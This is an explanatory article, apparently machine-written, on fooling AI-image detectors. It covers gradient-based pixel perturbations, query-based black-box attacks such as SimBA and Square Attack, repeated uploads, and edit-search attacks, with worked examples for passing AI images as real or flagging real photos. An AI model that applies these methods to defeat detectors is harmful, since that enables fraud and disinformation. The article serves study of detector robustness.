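# Evading public AI-image detectors with small pixel changes and repeated queries

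## How a public detector turns an image into a verdict

An AI-image detector is a program that estimates whether a picture was made by a generative AI model such as Midjourney or Stable Diffusion, or by a camera or a person. Hive, a company that sells one, suggests in *Image and Video Detection* that social networks use it to flag synthetic pictures and that insurers use it to detect fraudulent claims. Many such services have a web page where anyone can upload a picture and see the result. Researchers have known since at least 2020 that these detectors, like other image classifiers, can be fooled by very slight, calculated changes to an image's pixels, which can make a detector classify an AI image as a photograph. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. One way to find one is to submit many versions of the same image and track how the result changes, which anyone can do through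 a public upload page.

### From upload to answer

Twitter once verified an account for Andrew Walz, a congressional candidate in Rhode Island whom a 17-year-old student had invented. The student took Walz's portrait from a website that shows synthetic faces. Carlini and Farid (2020) ran the portrait through a detector in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, and this section uses it as an example.

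An ordinary image file represents a picture as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. The usual neural networks take images of one fixed size, so the software first shrinks or crops the upload. Carlini and Farid used images 224 pixels wide and high, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and rescaled each number to between 0 and 1. The rest of the process uses only this list of numbers.

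The model is a function that takes the list and returns a single number, the score. Its makers collect AI images and real ones, then adjust the function's parameters until it gives high scores to the AI images and low scores to the real ones. Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues, who built the detector in the Walz example, used 720,000 images, half of them real and half from one generator. *AI-generated Image Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes UnivCLIP, which feeds the image to CLIP, a large general-purpose image model, and trains only a small last step on CLIP's output. If φ(x) stands for the features that CLIP computes from image x, the score is σ(w·φ(x) + b), where w and b are the trained parameters and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The paper compares it with FreqDetect, which turns the image grey, converts it into a table of frequencies (how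 much fine and coarse pattern it contains) and scores that table.

Wang's detector gave the Walz portrait a score of 87% fake. The verdict depends on the threshold, the score above which an image is labelled AI. At a threshold of 0.5, the portrait is labelled AI. At 0.9, it would pass as real. Hive's *AI-Generated and Deepfake Content Detection Playground* recommends 0.9 for Hive's own model, and Hive advises customers to start there and adjust the threshold to their purpose. Two models' scores need not mean the same thing, so applying Hive's threshold to Wang's score is only an illustration. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of attacked images, used a threshold of 0.5 for both Hive and its competitor Sightengine. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested one detector, RINE, that returned grades of evidence, and counted "moderate evidence" or more as AI. Another detector, B-Free, returned a raw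 number that had not been passed through σ, so the paper set its threshold at zero, which σ maps to 0.5.

Public detectors differ more in what they show the user than in how they work. Some print only a label. According to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), Illuminarty gives a probability, marks the regions that look generated, and can name the likely generator. A service may also decline to answer. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) describes the usual rule, which is to give each image a confidence value and reject those below a second cut-off, so that doubtful AI images are not labelled "real". Hive's responses still contain a field named "inconclusive", but it is a leftover and is always zero.

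### Traces and watermarks

Wang's and Sightengine's detectors are both passive, meaning they work from traces that image generation leaves in the pixels as a side effect. According to Sightengine's *AI-Generated Image Detection*, the company's model ignores metadata and invisible watermarks, so removing them has no effect.

A watermark detector checks for a signal that the generator's operator deliberately put into the image. In the procedure Guo and colleagues describe, a decoder extracts a hidden message from the image, the program measures the distance between that message and the true one, and the verdict is "AI" if the distance falls below a threshold. Their tests of StegaStamp, a research watermark, used a 32-bit message and a threshold that a random string would pass less than once in 10,000 tries. This requires at least 27 matching bits, which a random string reaches about 6 times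 in 100,000. An unmarked photograph should match about 16. If the watermark is chosen at random, the designer can calculate the false alarm rate in advance. The maker of a passive detector has to measure that rate on samples of real photographs, and it may not hold for photographs unlike those samples.

When a passive detector returns "not detected", the image's score fell below the threshold. The reliability of that result depends on whether the detector was trained on images from a similar generator. Guo and colleagues trained UnivCLIP on images from one generator and found that its accuracy was 0.99 on images of the same kind, but 0.58 on images from another generator and another photo collection, where guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy can also drop on newer generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) includes seven detectors in its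 comparison as their makers released them. One of them, B-Free, was right in 98.9% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 72.1% on GPT-Image-2. The seven ranged from about 49% to 75% on GPT-Image-2, so a "real" verdict from any of them is weak evidence that a recent picture is real.

A "not detected" result from a watermark detector means that the program did not find one particular signal. OpenAI's *Content provenance* documents a checker for the company's own marks and explains that an OpenAI image can still come back negative if someone stripped its metadata, its watermark has degraded, or it was made with an old model or before the marks existed. An AI image from another company's model may also come back negative. Google's public SynthID Detector covers several companies' products and carries a notice that it is not a general AI detector, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens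 Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public*. Google's check inside its Gemini app can also return an unclear result. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that this can happen when a picture has too little detail to carry a watermark or when the AI edit was too small.

A positive result from a watermark detector is correspondingly stronger evidence, and it also identifies the image's origin. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, who built Google's watermark, stress in *SynthID-Image* (2025) that even a reliable passive detector would leave the exact source unknown in most cases.

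### Counting the mistakes

A detector can fail by missing an AI image or by flagging a real one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI images it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real images it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold.

Suppose a detector scores ten AI images at 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.78, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.20. Of twenty real photographs, sixteen score below 0.15 and the other four score 0.35, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.88.

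| Threshold | AI images flagged | TPR | Real images flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| 0.65 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 2 of 20 | 10% |

The model is the same in every row. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen AI image scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5. The example has 10 AI images and 20 real ones, which make 200 pairs. The AI image scores higher in 188 of them, so the AUROC is 0.94. This is high even though the detector misses six of the ten AI images at a threshold of 0.9, so papers often also report the TPR at 5% FPR. This is the share of AI images caught when the threshold is set so that one real image in twenty is falsely flagged. In the example, it is 70%.

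Real detectors show the same gap between AUROC and the share of AI images caught at a low false-positive rate. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested four research detectors on unattacked images. The best, UnivFD, reached an AUROC of 0.914 but caught only 65.9% of AI images at a 5% false-positive rate. The four averaged 0.875 and 59.7%. When the researchers shrank the images to 75% of their size and compressed them as JPEGs at quality 50, roughly what a social network does to an upload, the averages fell to 0.801 and 48.5%.

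A 5% FPR also allows many false alarms. Carlini and Farid used the same rate but called it high because synthetic images were rare among ordinary pictures. If 100 of 10,000 uploads are AI images, a detector with a TPR of 70% at 5% FPR catches 70 of them and wrongly flags 495 genuine photographs. Gowal and colleagues therefore calibrate watermark detectors to an FPR of 0.1%, which would wrongly flag about ten photographs in the same set. A passive detector can reach that rate only by raising its threshold, which makes it miss more AI images.

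### How much an attacker changes

An adversarial perturbation is a list of 150,528 small numbers, one to add to each number in the image. Researchers mostly state its size in one of two ways.

The first is the largest change to any single value. Researchers cap this change with a perturbation budget, written ε. The most common choice is ε = 8/255, which Mavali and colleagues used for all their main attacks and which also appears in *RAID*. Stored values run from 0 to 255, so this budget allows a change of up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The smallest practical budget for an ordinary file is 1/255, or one level. Carlini and Farid found that a smaller perturbation disappeared when the image was saved, because the file format rounded it away.

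The other measure is the root-mean-square change, usually labelled RMSE, which is the square root of the average squared change over all the values. An RMSE of 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1 equals 0.05 × 255 = 12.75 levels. If no value changes by more than 8 levels, the RMSE is at most 8/255, or about 0.031. But an RMSE limit restricts only the overall change, so an attacker can concentrate it in a few values. An RMSE of 0.05 would allow 376 of the 150,528 values to jump from 0 to 255 while the others stay the same, and those specks would be easy to see.

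Neither number measures how noticeable a change is to people, as Carlini and Farid acknowledge. Eight levels of noise are easier to see in a clear sky than in grass. Some studies therefore add a perceptual measure such as LPIPS, which runs both versions of the picture through a neural network and compares the resulting features.

### What an attacker can see, and what for

How an attacker finds a perturbation depends on their access to the detector, which can be divided into four levels. An attacker with the full model, including its code and parameters, can calculate how each of the 150,528 values affects the score. This is called a white-box attack, and it is realistic wherever a research group has published its detector. An attacker without the model may instead compute the perturbation on a substitute detector trained for the same task and rely on the target making the same mistake.

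The remaining two levels use the service's own answers. In a score-based attack, the service returns numbers. Sightengine's sample response gives the score to three decimal places and can include eighteen more scores, one for each family of generators, so an attacker can see that a change to the image moved the score from 0.982 to 0.979. In a verdict-only attack, the original and altered images both come back as "AI", and the attacker learns much less. OpenAI's checker returns only "detected" or "not detected" for the watermark. Because scores are so much more useful to attackers, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) advises against disclosing them even to trusted partners.

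Keeping the model secret prevents only white-box access. Carlini and Farid argue that a defender should assume the attacker knows what type of detector is in place, and most later tests are based on the same assumption.

Attackers also differ in what they want. Guo and colleagues call it a removal attack when an AI image passes as real, and a forgery attack when a real image gets flagged as AI. Removal would have helped the invented candidate from Rhode Island. Forgery helps someone who wants to discredit an authentic photograph, such as a politician it embarrasses. Forgery was harder against Wang's detector. Carlini and Farid could pass half of the fakes as real by changing 1% of the pixels by one level each, but they had to change just under 7% to get half of the real images flagged. A high threshold makes removal easier and forgery harder. At a threshold of 0.9, an AI image with a score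 of 0.95 has to lose only a little over 0.05, while a photograph with a score of 0.02 has to gain 0.88.

Watermarks have a similar asymmetry, at least by number of bits. An attacker must flip 6 of the StegaStamp mark's 32 bits to remove it. An ordinary photograph matches about 16 of the bits by chance, so an attacker must correct about 11 more to plant the mark there.

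## Why a change too small to see can reverse the verdict

To make a detector classify an AI image as real, an attacker has to choose whether to raise or lower each of the image's 150,528 pixel values. An attacker who has the detector's code and parameters can make all of these choices with one calculation, and then no value has to change much.

### The gradient

The calculation produces the gradient, a list with one entry for every input value. Each entry gives the rate at which the detector's score rises as that value rises and the others stay fixed. If the entry for one red value is +0.02, changing that value by 0.01 moves the score by about 0.0002 in the same direction. Where the entry is negative, the attacker has to raise the value to lower the score.

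Training a neural network involves computing a list like this many times. The training software starts at the network's output and works back through the layers to calculate how each parameter affects the error, a method called backpropagation. If it continues back to the pixels, it can calculate how each pixel value affects the score. This takes little computation. Carlini and Farid needed less than 0.1 seconds for each image they attacked.

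*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple rule for using the gradient. The attacker lowers each value by the full budget ε where its gradient entry is positive and raises it by ε where the entry is negative. The rule uses only the sign of each entry because the budget limits each value separately, so an attacker gains nothing by moving an unimportant value less than an important one.

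### How tiny changes add up

An invented detector shows why the rule works. Suppose it computes a number called the logit, z = w·x + b, directly from the 150,528 pixel values x, and converts it to a score σ(z). Some of the weights in w are positive and some negative, and their average absolute value is 0.005. The gradient of z with respect to the pixel values is w. Suppose the detector gives a picture a score of 87%, the same score Wang's detector gave the Walz portrait, so z = 1.90.

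The attacker changes every value by one level, 1/255, against the sign of its weight. On average, each change lowers z by about 0.00002. Together they lower it by

150,528 × 0.005 × 1/255 ≈ 2.95.

The logit falls from 1.90 to −1.05, and the score falls from 87% to about 26%.

| Change to every value | Logit z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 87% |
| One level, direction chosen at random | about 1.90 | about 87% |
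| One level, against the sign of the weight | −1.05 | 26% |
| Two levels, against the sign of the weight | −4.00 | 1.8% |

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the shift in z as ε × m × n, where ε is the largest change to any one value, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. ε stays the same however big the image is, but the shift grows with n. A 10-by-10-pixel thumbnail has only 300 values, so with weights of the same size, changing every value by one level would move z by 0.006.

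Random changes mostly cancel out, since about half of them push z up and half push it down. Their typical sum grows with the square root of n, here 388, so z moves by only about 0.008. Measurements on real detectors show the same contrast, though less extreme. *RAID* tested random noise with maximum sizes from 8/255 to 32/255, which lowered the detectors' AUROC by 9.8% to 15.9%. Calculated perturbations of the same maximum sizes lowered it by 64.8% to 86.8%, even though they were calculated on other detectors.

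A typical deep network is linear only within small regions of its input space, and its slope changes from one region to the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from a normal image to its adversarial version crossed many regions, significantly more than a path in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption by Goodfellow and colleagues that the two images lie close enough together for one slope to cover both. The sum above therefore shows how small changes can add up to a large one, but it cannot predict how far a particular network's score will move. Later attacks allow for this by taking several small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and pulling back any value that has gone over the budget.

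### Two versions of the attacker's problem

Researchers pose the attack in two standard ways. Let x be the image, δ the perturbation, f the score and τ the threshold. In the smallest-change version, the attacker looks for the δ of least size that gives

f(x + δ) < τ.

In the fixed-budget version, the attacker looks for the δ that makes f(x + δ) as low as possible while keeping every value in δ at or below ε.

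Gradient methods cannot easily handle a condition that is either met or not. For the smallest-change version, Carlini and Farid therefore minimised the size of δ plus c × f(x + δ), where the constant c sets the weight given to lowering the score. If c is too small, the image never crosses the threshold. If c is too large, the attack pushes the score lower than necessary. They searched for a value of c between these extremes.

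In the invented example, the score reaches 50% once z has fallen by 1.90. If all the weights have the same size, that takes a change of 0.64 levels to every value. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so the attacker would instead change 64% of the values by one level each. If the weights differ in size, the attacker would change the values with the largest weights first and so need to change fewer of them.

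A smallest-change attack stops just below the threshold. If the threshold flags 5% of real photographs, an AI image that has barely crossed it still scores higher than about 95% of real photographs. The verdict has flipped, but the AUROC would hardly change. To bring the AUROC towards zero, an attack has to make AI images score lower than nearly all real photographs, which a fixed-budget attack does if the budget is large enough.

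### The attacks of 2020

Carlini and Farid applied both versions to Wang's detector with full access to it. They used 10,000 AI images drawn at random from a set that Wang's group had released. The detector had an AUROC of 0.97 on that set, and they chose a threshold that gave a false positive rate of 5%.

They first looked for the smallest change by overall size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A size of 0.02 cut the true positive rate to 50%, and 0.1 cut it to 0.1%. Spread over 150,528 values, 0.02 is a root-mean-square change of about 0.013 levels, which is lost when the image is saved.

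The researchers then changed the method so that the changes would survive saving the image to a file. No value could move by more than one level, which amounts to flipping the lowest bit of the stored number. After each run they restored the pixels that had changed least, barred them from further change and ran the attack again, until the set of altered pixels stopped shrinking. Changing 1% of the pixels, about 500 in an image of this size, was enough for half of the AI images to pass as real. With 2% of the pixels changed, 71.3% passed, and with 4%, 89.7%. Nearly all passed with less than 11%. Fooling the invented linear detector required changing 64% of its input values, so Wang's detector was far more sensitive, at least at the pixels the attack picked out.

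The results were even more lopsided when each pixel could change by at most one level. Changing 40% of the pixels lowered the AUROC from 0.966 to 0.27, and changing all of them lowered it to 0.0005, meaning that almost every AI image scored lower than almost every real one. The detector scored a perturbed copy of the Walz portrait as 99% real. A second detector, by Joel Frank and colleagues, also identifies the likely generator, so Carlini and Farid counted an attack as successful only if the verdict was "real". For images from one generator, changing half of the pixels by one level cut this detector's true positive rate from 99% to 0%.

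Carlini and Farid also showed how to avoid calculating a new perturbation for every image. They computed a single square of noise, 24 pixels wide, that could go in the corner of any AI image. It was plainly visible, but it reduced the AUROC to 0.085. They also found one setting of the fine-detail input of StyleGAN, a face generator, that made its faces tend to pass as real without any change to the finished pixels. The faces looked as realistic as before, and the AUROC on them fell from 0.99 to 0.17.

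Carlini and Farid were surprised that they had to alter almost seven times as many pixels in real images as in AI images to get half of them misclassified. If the detector gives most real images scores very close to zero, those images start further from the threshold than AI images do, which would explain the gap.

Newer detectors did no better when the attacker had full access to the model. In *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024) attacked eight detectors using 1,000 real and 1,000 AI images. Four of the detectors were built on CLIP and four on convolutional networks, the older design that Wang used. Three attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image succeeded every time on all eight detectors. A single noise pattern for all images succeeded more than 70% of the time. In *RAID*, white-box attacks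 at ε = 16/255 reduced the AUROC to 0.00 for five of seven detectors and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two.

These budgets are much larger than a single level, and changes of that size may be visible. *RAID* declines to call its perturbations imperceptible. It reports that the structural similarity between attacked images and their originals averaged 0.85 at 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255, where identical images score 1. The 2020 results are therefore better evidence that an invisible change can be enough, because those attacks needed only one level.

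### Why detectors are so sensitive

Small pixel changes can fool ordinary image classifiers too, but the changes have to be larger. Carlini and Farid compared Wang's detector with a classifier of the same architecture that recognises objects in ImageNet photos, using images of the same size. Fooling the object classifier half the time took a change more than 16 times as large, though elsewhere in the paper they give the difference as roughly 10 times.

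Part of the reason is that detectors work from fainter evidence than object classifiers do. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, point out that a good object classifier still recognises a cow after compressing or resizing, because the cow is still there. A generated image often has nothing visibly wrong with it, so the detector has to rely on faint traces that the camera or the generator left in the pixels, and even processing that nobody notices can alter them. A perturbation of a level or two is about as faint as these traces, so it can cover or imitate them.

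In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three models with the same type of network. Two learned to tell real images from AI images, each on a different collection, and the third learned to tell dogs from cats. The researchers then attacked all three with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and measured how far the attack moved the network's internal features, the numbers its last layer uses to compute the answer. The detectors' features consistently moved further than the dog-and-cat classifier's, even at small budgets. All three models had the same architecture and only two possible answers, so the difference must come from the images and what the network learned to look for in them.

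Different detectors rely on different traces. De Rosa and colleagues split their perturbations into coarse and fine patterns and found that attacks on convolutional detectors mostly altered medium and fine detail, while attacks on CLIP detectors altered coarser patterns. As a check, they tested one detector of each type on images with progressively more fine detail blurred away. The CLIP detector reached its best performance with only the coarser part of the picture, while the convolutional one needed an additional band of finer detail to do as well. Ignoring the finest detail does not make a detector safer, because an attack can alter the patterns it does use.

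Some of the traces a detector uses may have nothing to do with image generation. Carlini and Farid averaged the perturbations for 2,000 AI images and found a regular pattern aligned with a grid of 8-by-8-pixel squares, the same size as the blocks used in JPEG compression. They suspected that the detector had learned to use compression marks in its training data, but they had not confirmed it.

Later work makes the suspicion plausible. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists the image formats in common training sets. In Wang's set, most of the real photographs had been through JPEG compression before being saved as PNGs, and the AI images had not. Grommelt and colleagues ran their own experiments on GenImage, which has the same imbalance. Compressing its AI images made detectors more likely to call them real, but that could have been because compression destroyed the generator's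 traces. They therefore tested uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. One detector correctly labelled 80.5% of them as real, but this rose to 94.8% after light compression (JPEG quality 95) and 100% at quality 60, so compression itself made the detector more likely to call a picture real.

Ricker and colleagues produced the effect on purpose. They trained three copies of a CLIP-based detector on 800 photographs and 800 matching AI images. They compressed only the photographs for the first copy, only the AI images for the second, and images of both kinds at random for the third. They then compressed test images to various degrees and recorded the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

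| Images compressed in training | Change in score, real images | Change in score, AI images |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| AI only | +0.62 | +0.25 |
| Both, at random | +0.08 | −0.03 |

With the first copy, anyone could make an AI image look more real just by saving it as a JPEG, without calculating anything.

This doesn't settle why the detector attacked in 2020 could be fooled. Wang's group compressed images at random during training, which should weaken a JPEG clue, as it did in the third copy. JPEG marks can't be the whole explanation either, because De Rosa and colleagues also trained all eight of their detectors with random compression, and every one failed. Cleaning up the training data removes an easy way to fool a detector, but the detector still relies on faint traces.

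### Detectors without a trained classifier

Some newer detectors do not learn the difference between real and AI images at all, and so cannot pick up accidental clues from a training set of that kind. The best-known type uses a component of the image generator itself. Many generators, including Stable Diffusion and Flux, work on a compressed version of the picture. They contain an autoencoder, which has an encoder E that compresses an image and a decoder D that turns the compressed version back into pixels. A generated image has already come out of such a decoder, so compressing and restoring it again changes it little. A real photograph usually changes more. The detector AEROBLADE uses this reconstruction error as its score, measured with the perceptual distance LPIPS:

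error = LPIPS(x, D(E(x))).

A low error points to AI, so an attacker who wants an AI image to pass has to raise it.

Even without an attacker, such scores depend heavily on small implementation choices. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, rebuilt an AEROBLADE-style detector and ran it on 1,500 images. Replacing the small network inside LPIPS with another raised the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.825. On images from the generator BigGAN, the AUROC was 0.911 or 0.528 depending on whether they resized the images first. They also tested another training-free score, which adds slight noise to an image and measures how similar a network's features remain. With the faintest noise, the average similarity was 0.9952 for real images and 0.9948 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the AUROC on those images was 0.534, close to guessing. They did not test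 adversarial perturbations.

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) tests AEROBLADE and two refinements of it, HFI and RDD. HFI subtracts the error of a blurred copy so that plain backgrounds count for less, and RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy. These detectors have no trained classifier, but the autoencoder and LPIPS are both neural networks, so the reconstruction error has a gradient that an attacker can follow.

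Demchenko and colleagues used that gradient in two attacks. One raised the reconstruction error directly. The other changed the compressed version of the image as much as possible, so that the decoder would have trouble restoring the image. They perturbed 300 AI images from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and compared them with 100 unaltered photographs. For all three detectors, the AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below at a budget of 3/255 or 4/255, which means the score no longer separated AI images from real ones.

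Neither attack used the detector's code. The same perturbed images worked against all three detectors because all three rely on the same error. They also worked, though less well, when the detector used a different autoencoder from the attacker's. Keeping the model secret, as is usual, therefore gives little protection here, because anyone who makes an image with an open generator already has its autoencoder, the most important part of the detector.

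The result comes from a small sample, and the direct attack, the stronger of the two, left more noticeable changes than the attack on the compressed version. Light JPEG compression slightly weakened the perturbations, though heavier compression also hurt detection of unattacked images. One part of RDD, which measures how well the generator can remove noise from the compressed image, became more reliable as the perturbation grew, because the perturbed images looked less like anything the generator would produce. This recovered some of the lost performance against the attack on the compressed version, but much less against the direct one. Demchenko and colleagues expect their attacks to work less well on images from private generators, whose autoencoders the attacker may not have.

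*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding in a larger experiment and extends it to detectors that combine reconstruction with a trained classifier. It tested AEROBLADE and two such detectors, DIRE and LaRE². DIRE runs an image backwards through a diffusion model until it becomes noise, regenerates it, and trains a classifier on the differences. LaRE² measures a similar error in the compressed version of the image. Backpropagating through DIRE's many steps would normally take an impractical amount of memory, so the team used a known method that avoids storing the steps. With white-box access and a budget of 8/255, they reduced the accuracy of all three detectors to nearly 0% on each of four sets of 10,000 images.

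They traced the failure to the size of the signal. For each image they calculated

ρ = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖,

where φ(x) is the reconstruction error the detector works from, x′ is the attacked image, and the bars stand for overall size. A ρ of 0.1 would mean that the attack had changed the error by a tenth of its own size. For DIRE, the average was close to 0.9. The reconstruction error is so small to begin with that a perturbation of a few levels nearly drowns it out. LaRE² had a lower ρ, and it was also the one that adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, made somewhat harder to fool.

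## What repeated queries reveal about a detector

The white-box attacks of 2020 computed a gradient from the detector's parameters. Someone who can only use an upload page cannot do that, but can submit many images and compare the results. The simplest method needs only the detector's verdicts and changes no pixels.

### Uploading another picture

The student who invented Andrew Walz did not need that particular face, as Carlini and Farid point out. Any convincing portrait would have served, so a forger can upload one generated portrait after another until the detector misses one. If the detector catches 90% of AI images, each portrait has one chance in ten of passing, and the forger needs ten uploads on average. The chance that at least one of n portraits passes is

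1 − 0.9^n.

If a detector catches 90% of AI portraits and each result is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 52% for 7 portraits, 65% for 10, 90% for 22 and 99% for 44. On average, it takes 10 uploads to get one through. That average rises to only 100 if the detector catches 99% of AI images, and falls to between two and three if it catches 59.7%, the average in Mavali and colleagues' tests.

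The formula assumes that every picture has the same chance of passing, regardless of whether earlier ones passed. But real detectors miss some kinds of picture far more often than others, as B-Free's weaker results on GPT-Image-2 showed. A forger may therefore fail repeatedly with one generator and succeed quickly with another.

*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reports a failed attack on its detector, which gives each picture a score called the A-index and abstains if the score is too low to certify the picture as real. The attacker made 100 pictures from one prompt with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and chose the one with the highest score. That score was 0.0148, about 40% of the lower of the detector's two thresholds, and a gradient attack with a budget of 8/255 raised it by only 0.0006. If each picture had had a 10% chance of passing, all 100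 would have failed in about one of every 38,000 such tests. However, the test covered a single prompt, and a detector that may abstain can set a much stricter standard than one that has to label every upload.

A forger who has already settled on one picture cannot swap it for another, and has to search among slightly altered copies of it.

### Reading the gradient from scores

A made-up detector with three pixel values shows how an attacker can work out the gradient from scores. It computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 1.5 and returns the score σ(z). The attacker doesn't know the weights or the offset, and has an AI image with the values 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. For this image z = 0.8 and the score is 0.69, so at a threshold of 0.5 the detector labels it "AI". The attacker submits the original image, then three copies, each with a different value raised by 0.01.

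| Query | Values sent | Score returned | Difference from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.690 | |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.694 | +0.004 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.41, 0.50 | 0.688 | −0.002 |
| 4 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.51 | 0.696 | +0.006 |

Four queries reveal the sign of every entry in the gradient. To lower the score, the attacker decreases the first and third values and increases the second. The score differences are in the ratio 2 : −1 : 3, the same as the hidden weights. Changing each value by 0.2 in these directions gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, which the detector scores at 0.40 and labels "real".

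Rounding the scores makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. If the service gave whole percentages, the four answers would be 69, 69, 69 and 70, and only the third sign would show. With nudges of 0.1 instead of 0.01, they would be 69, 73, 67 and 75, and all three signs would show again.

The same procedure on a real image takes 150,529 queries, one for the image and one for each of its values. A single gradient would cost about $226 at the $1.50 per thousand queries that Google charged for its image-labelling service in 2019. The attacker would need a new gradient after each step, as in a white-box attack.

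The limited precision of reported scores is a second obstacle. In the invented linear detector with 150,528 weights and a score of 87%, raising one value by one level moves the score by about two millionths. Sightengine reports scores to three decimal places, so a change that small would not be visible.

### Testing many values at once

Attackers therefore change many values in one query. Moving every value one level up or down at random typically changes the same linear detector's score by about 0.0009, which is just visible in the third decimal place. If the score rises, the opposite pattern would lower it. One query reveals almost nothing about any single value, but the attacker can send many random patterns, multiply each by the change in score it caused, and add them up. The sum points roughly along the gradient.

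A rough estimate of the gradient can still be useful. If the attacker measures k of n possible patterns, all at right angles to each other, the resulting estimate captures on average a fraction √(k/n) of the gradient's length. Measuring 1% of the patterns takes about 1,500 queries and captures a tenth of the length, so the attacker must change the image ten times as much to get the same effect. For the linear detector, this means a root-mean-square change of 6.4 levels instead of 0.64.

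*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reviews the early score-based attacks. Most of them estimated gradients in this way and needed many queries on large images. Later versions used fewer queries by searching fewer dimensions, for instance only coarse patterns.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, an attack that does not estimate the gradient. SimBA picks a direction at random, takes a small step along it and keeps the step if the score falls. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that does not help either, it drops the direction. The idea is that when the decision boundary is close, the attacker does not need to choose the route carefully. An update took 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. SimBA uses each direction only once, and all the directions are at right angles to one another, so no step can undo an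 earlier one. The total size of the change grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 steps it is at most ten times the length of a single step.

A direction can be one colour value of one pixel or a coarse wave pattern across the whole picture. Adding or subtracting a random coarse pattern lowered the score in 98% of cases, compared with 73% for a single colour value.

These tests targeted ordinary object classifiers. SimBA fooled the classifier ResNet-50 on 98.6% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with single values, using 1,665 queries on average, and on 97.8% with coarse patterns, using 1,283. A few difficult images raised these averages, and the medians were 944 and 582. SimBA was also tested on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels what a picture shows. It removed the original top three labels for 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries, which cost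 at most $7.50 an image at Google's price.

Square Attack needs fewer queries because it makes better guesses. It starts by covering the picture with thin vertical stripes that use the whole perturbation budget. It then picks a randomly placed square, resets each colour within it to the upper or lower limit of the budget, and keeps the change if the score improves. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

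The shape of the altered area matters because convolutional networks process an image through small square windows, and a square of altered pixels completely fills more of these windows than any other shape of the same area. When scattered pixels replaced the squares, the average number of queries for ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339.

With a budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels, Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on every test image, with a median of 11 queries. On another classifier, VGG, the median was 1, so the opening stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images.

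These counts are not directly comparable with SimBA's, because SimBA's changes averaged only 2.6 levels (root-mean-square). Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared the two attacks under the same limit on the overall size of the change, equivalent to about 3.3 levels. On the images where every attack succeeded, Square Attack needed 287 queries on average and SimBA needed 563. A large part of the gap between 73 and 1,665 queries therefore comes from the larger changes Square Attack was allowed to make.

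Random search also works in some cases where a white-box attack fails. Some models have misleading gradients, so a white-box attack can miss small changes that would fool them. On one such model, a classifier of handwritten digits, a white-box attack with 100 restarts left accuracy at 59.8%. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's scores, reduced it to 16.7%. Hiding or distorting the gradient therefore does little to protect a detector that publishes its scores.

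### Searching among ordinary edits

AI-image detectors react strongly to compression and blurring, so an attacker can also search among ordinary edits. In *Take Fake as Real*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2024) do this with an attack called R²BA, which applies blur, JPEG compression, faint noise and a spot of light, one after the other. The attacker searches over only eight numbers, which set the strength of the edits and the position of the light, instead of 150,528 pixel values.

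R²BA first edits the AI image in 100 random ways and sends every version to the detector. If none passes, it shifts each version's settings towards the best ones found so far and sends another 100, for up to ten rounds. It keeps the passing version most similar to the original.

The score is useful because the combined effect of edits is hard to predict. On one collection of images, blurring alone got 18% of the AI images past a detector called FatFormer, and blurring followed by compression got 87% past it. Against a version of UnivFD, adding compression after blurring lowered the share from 12% to 2%.

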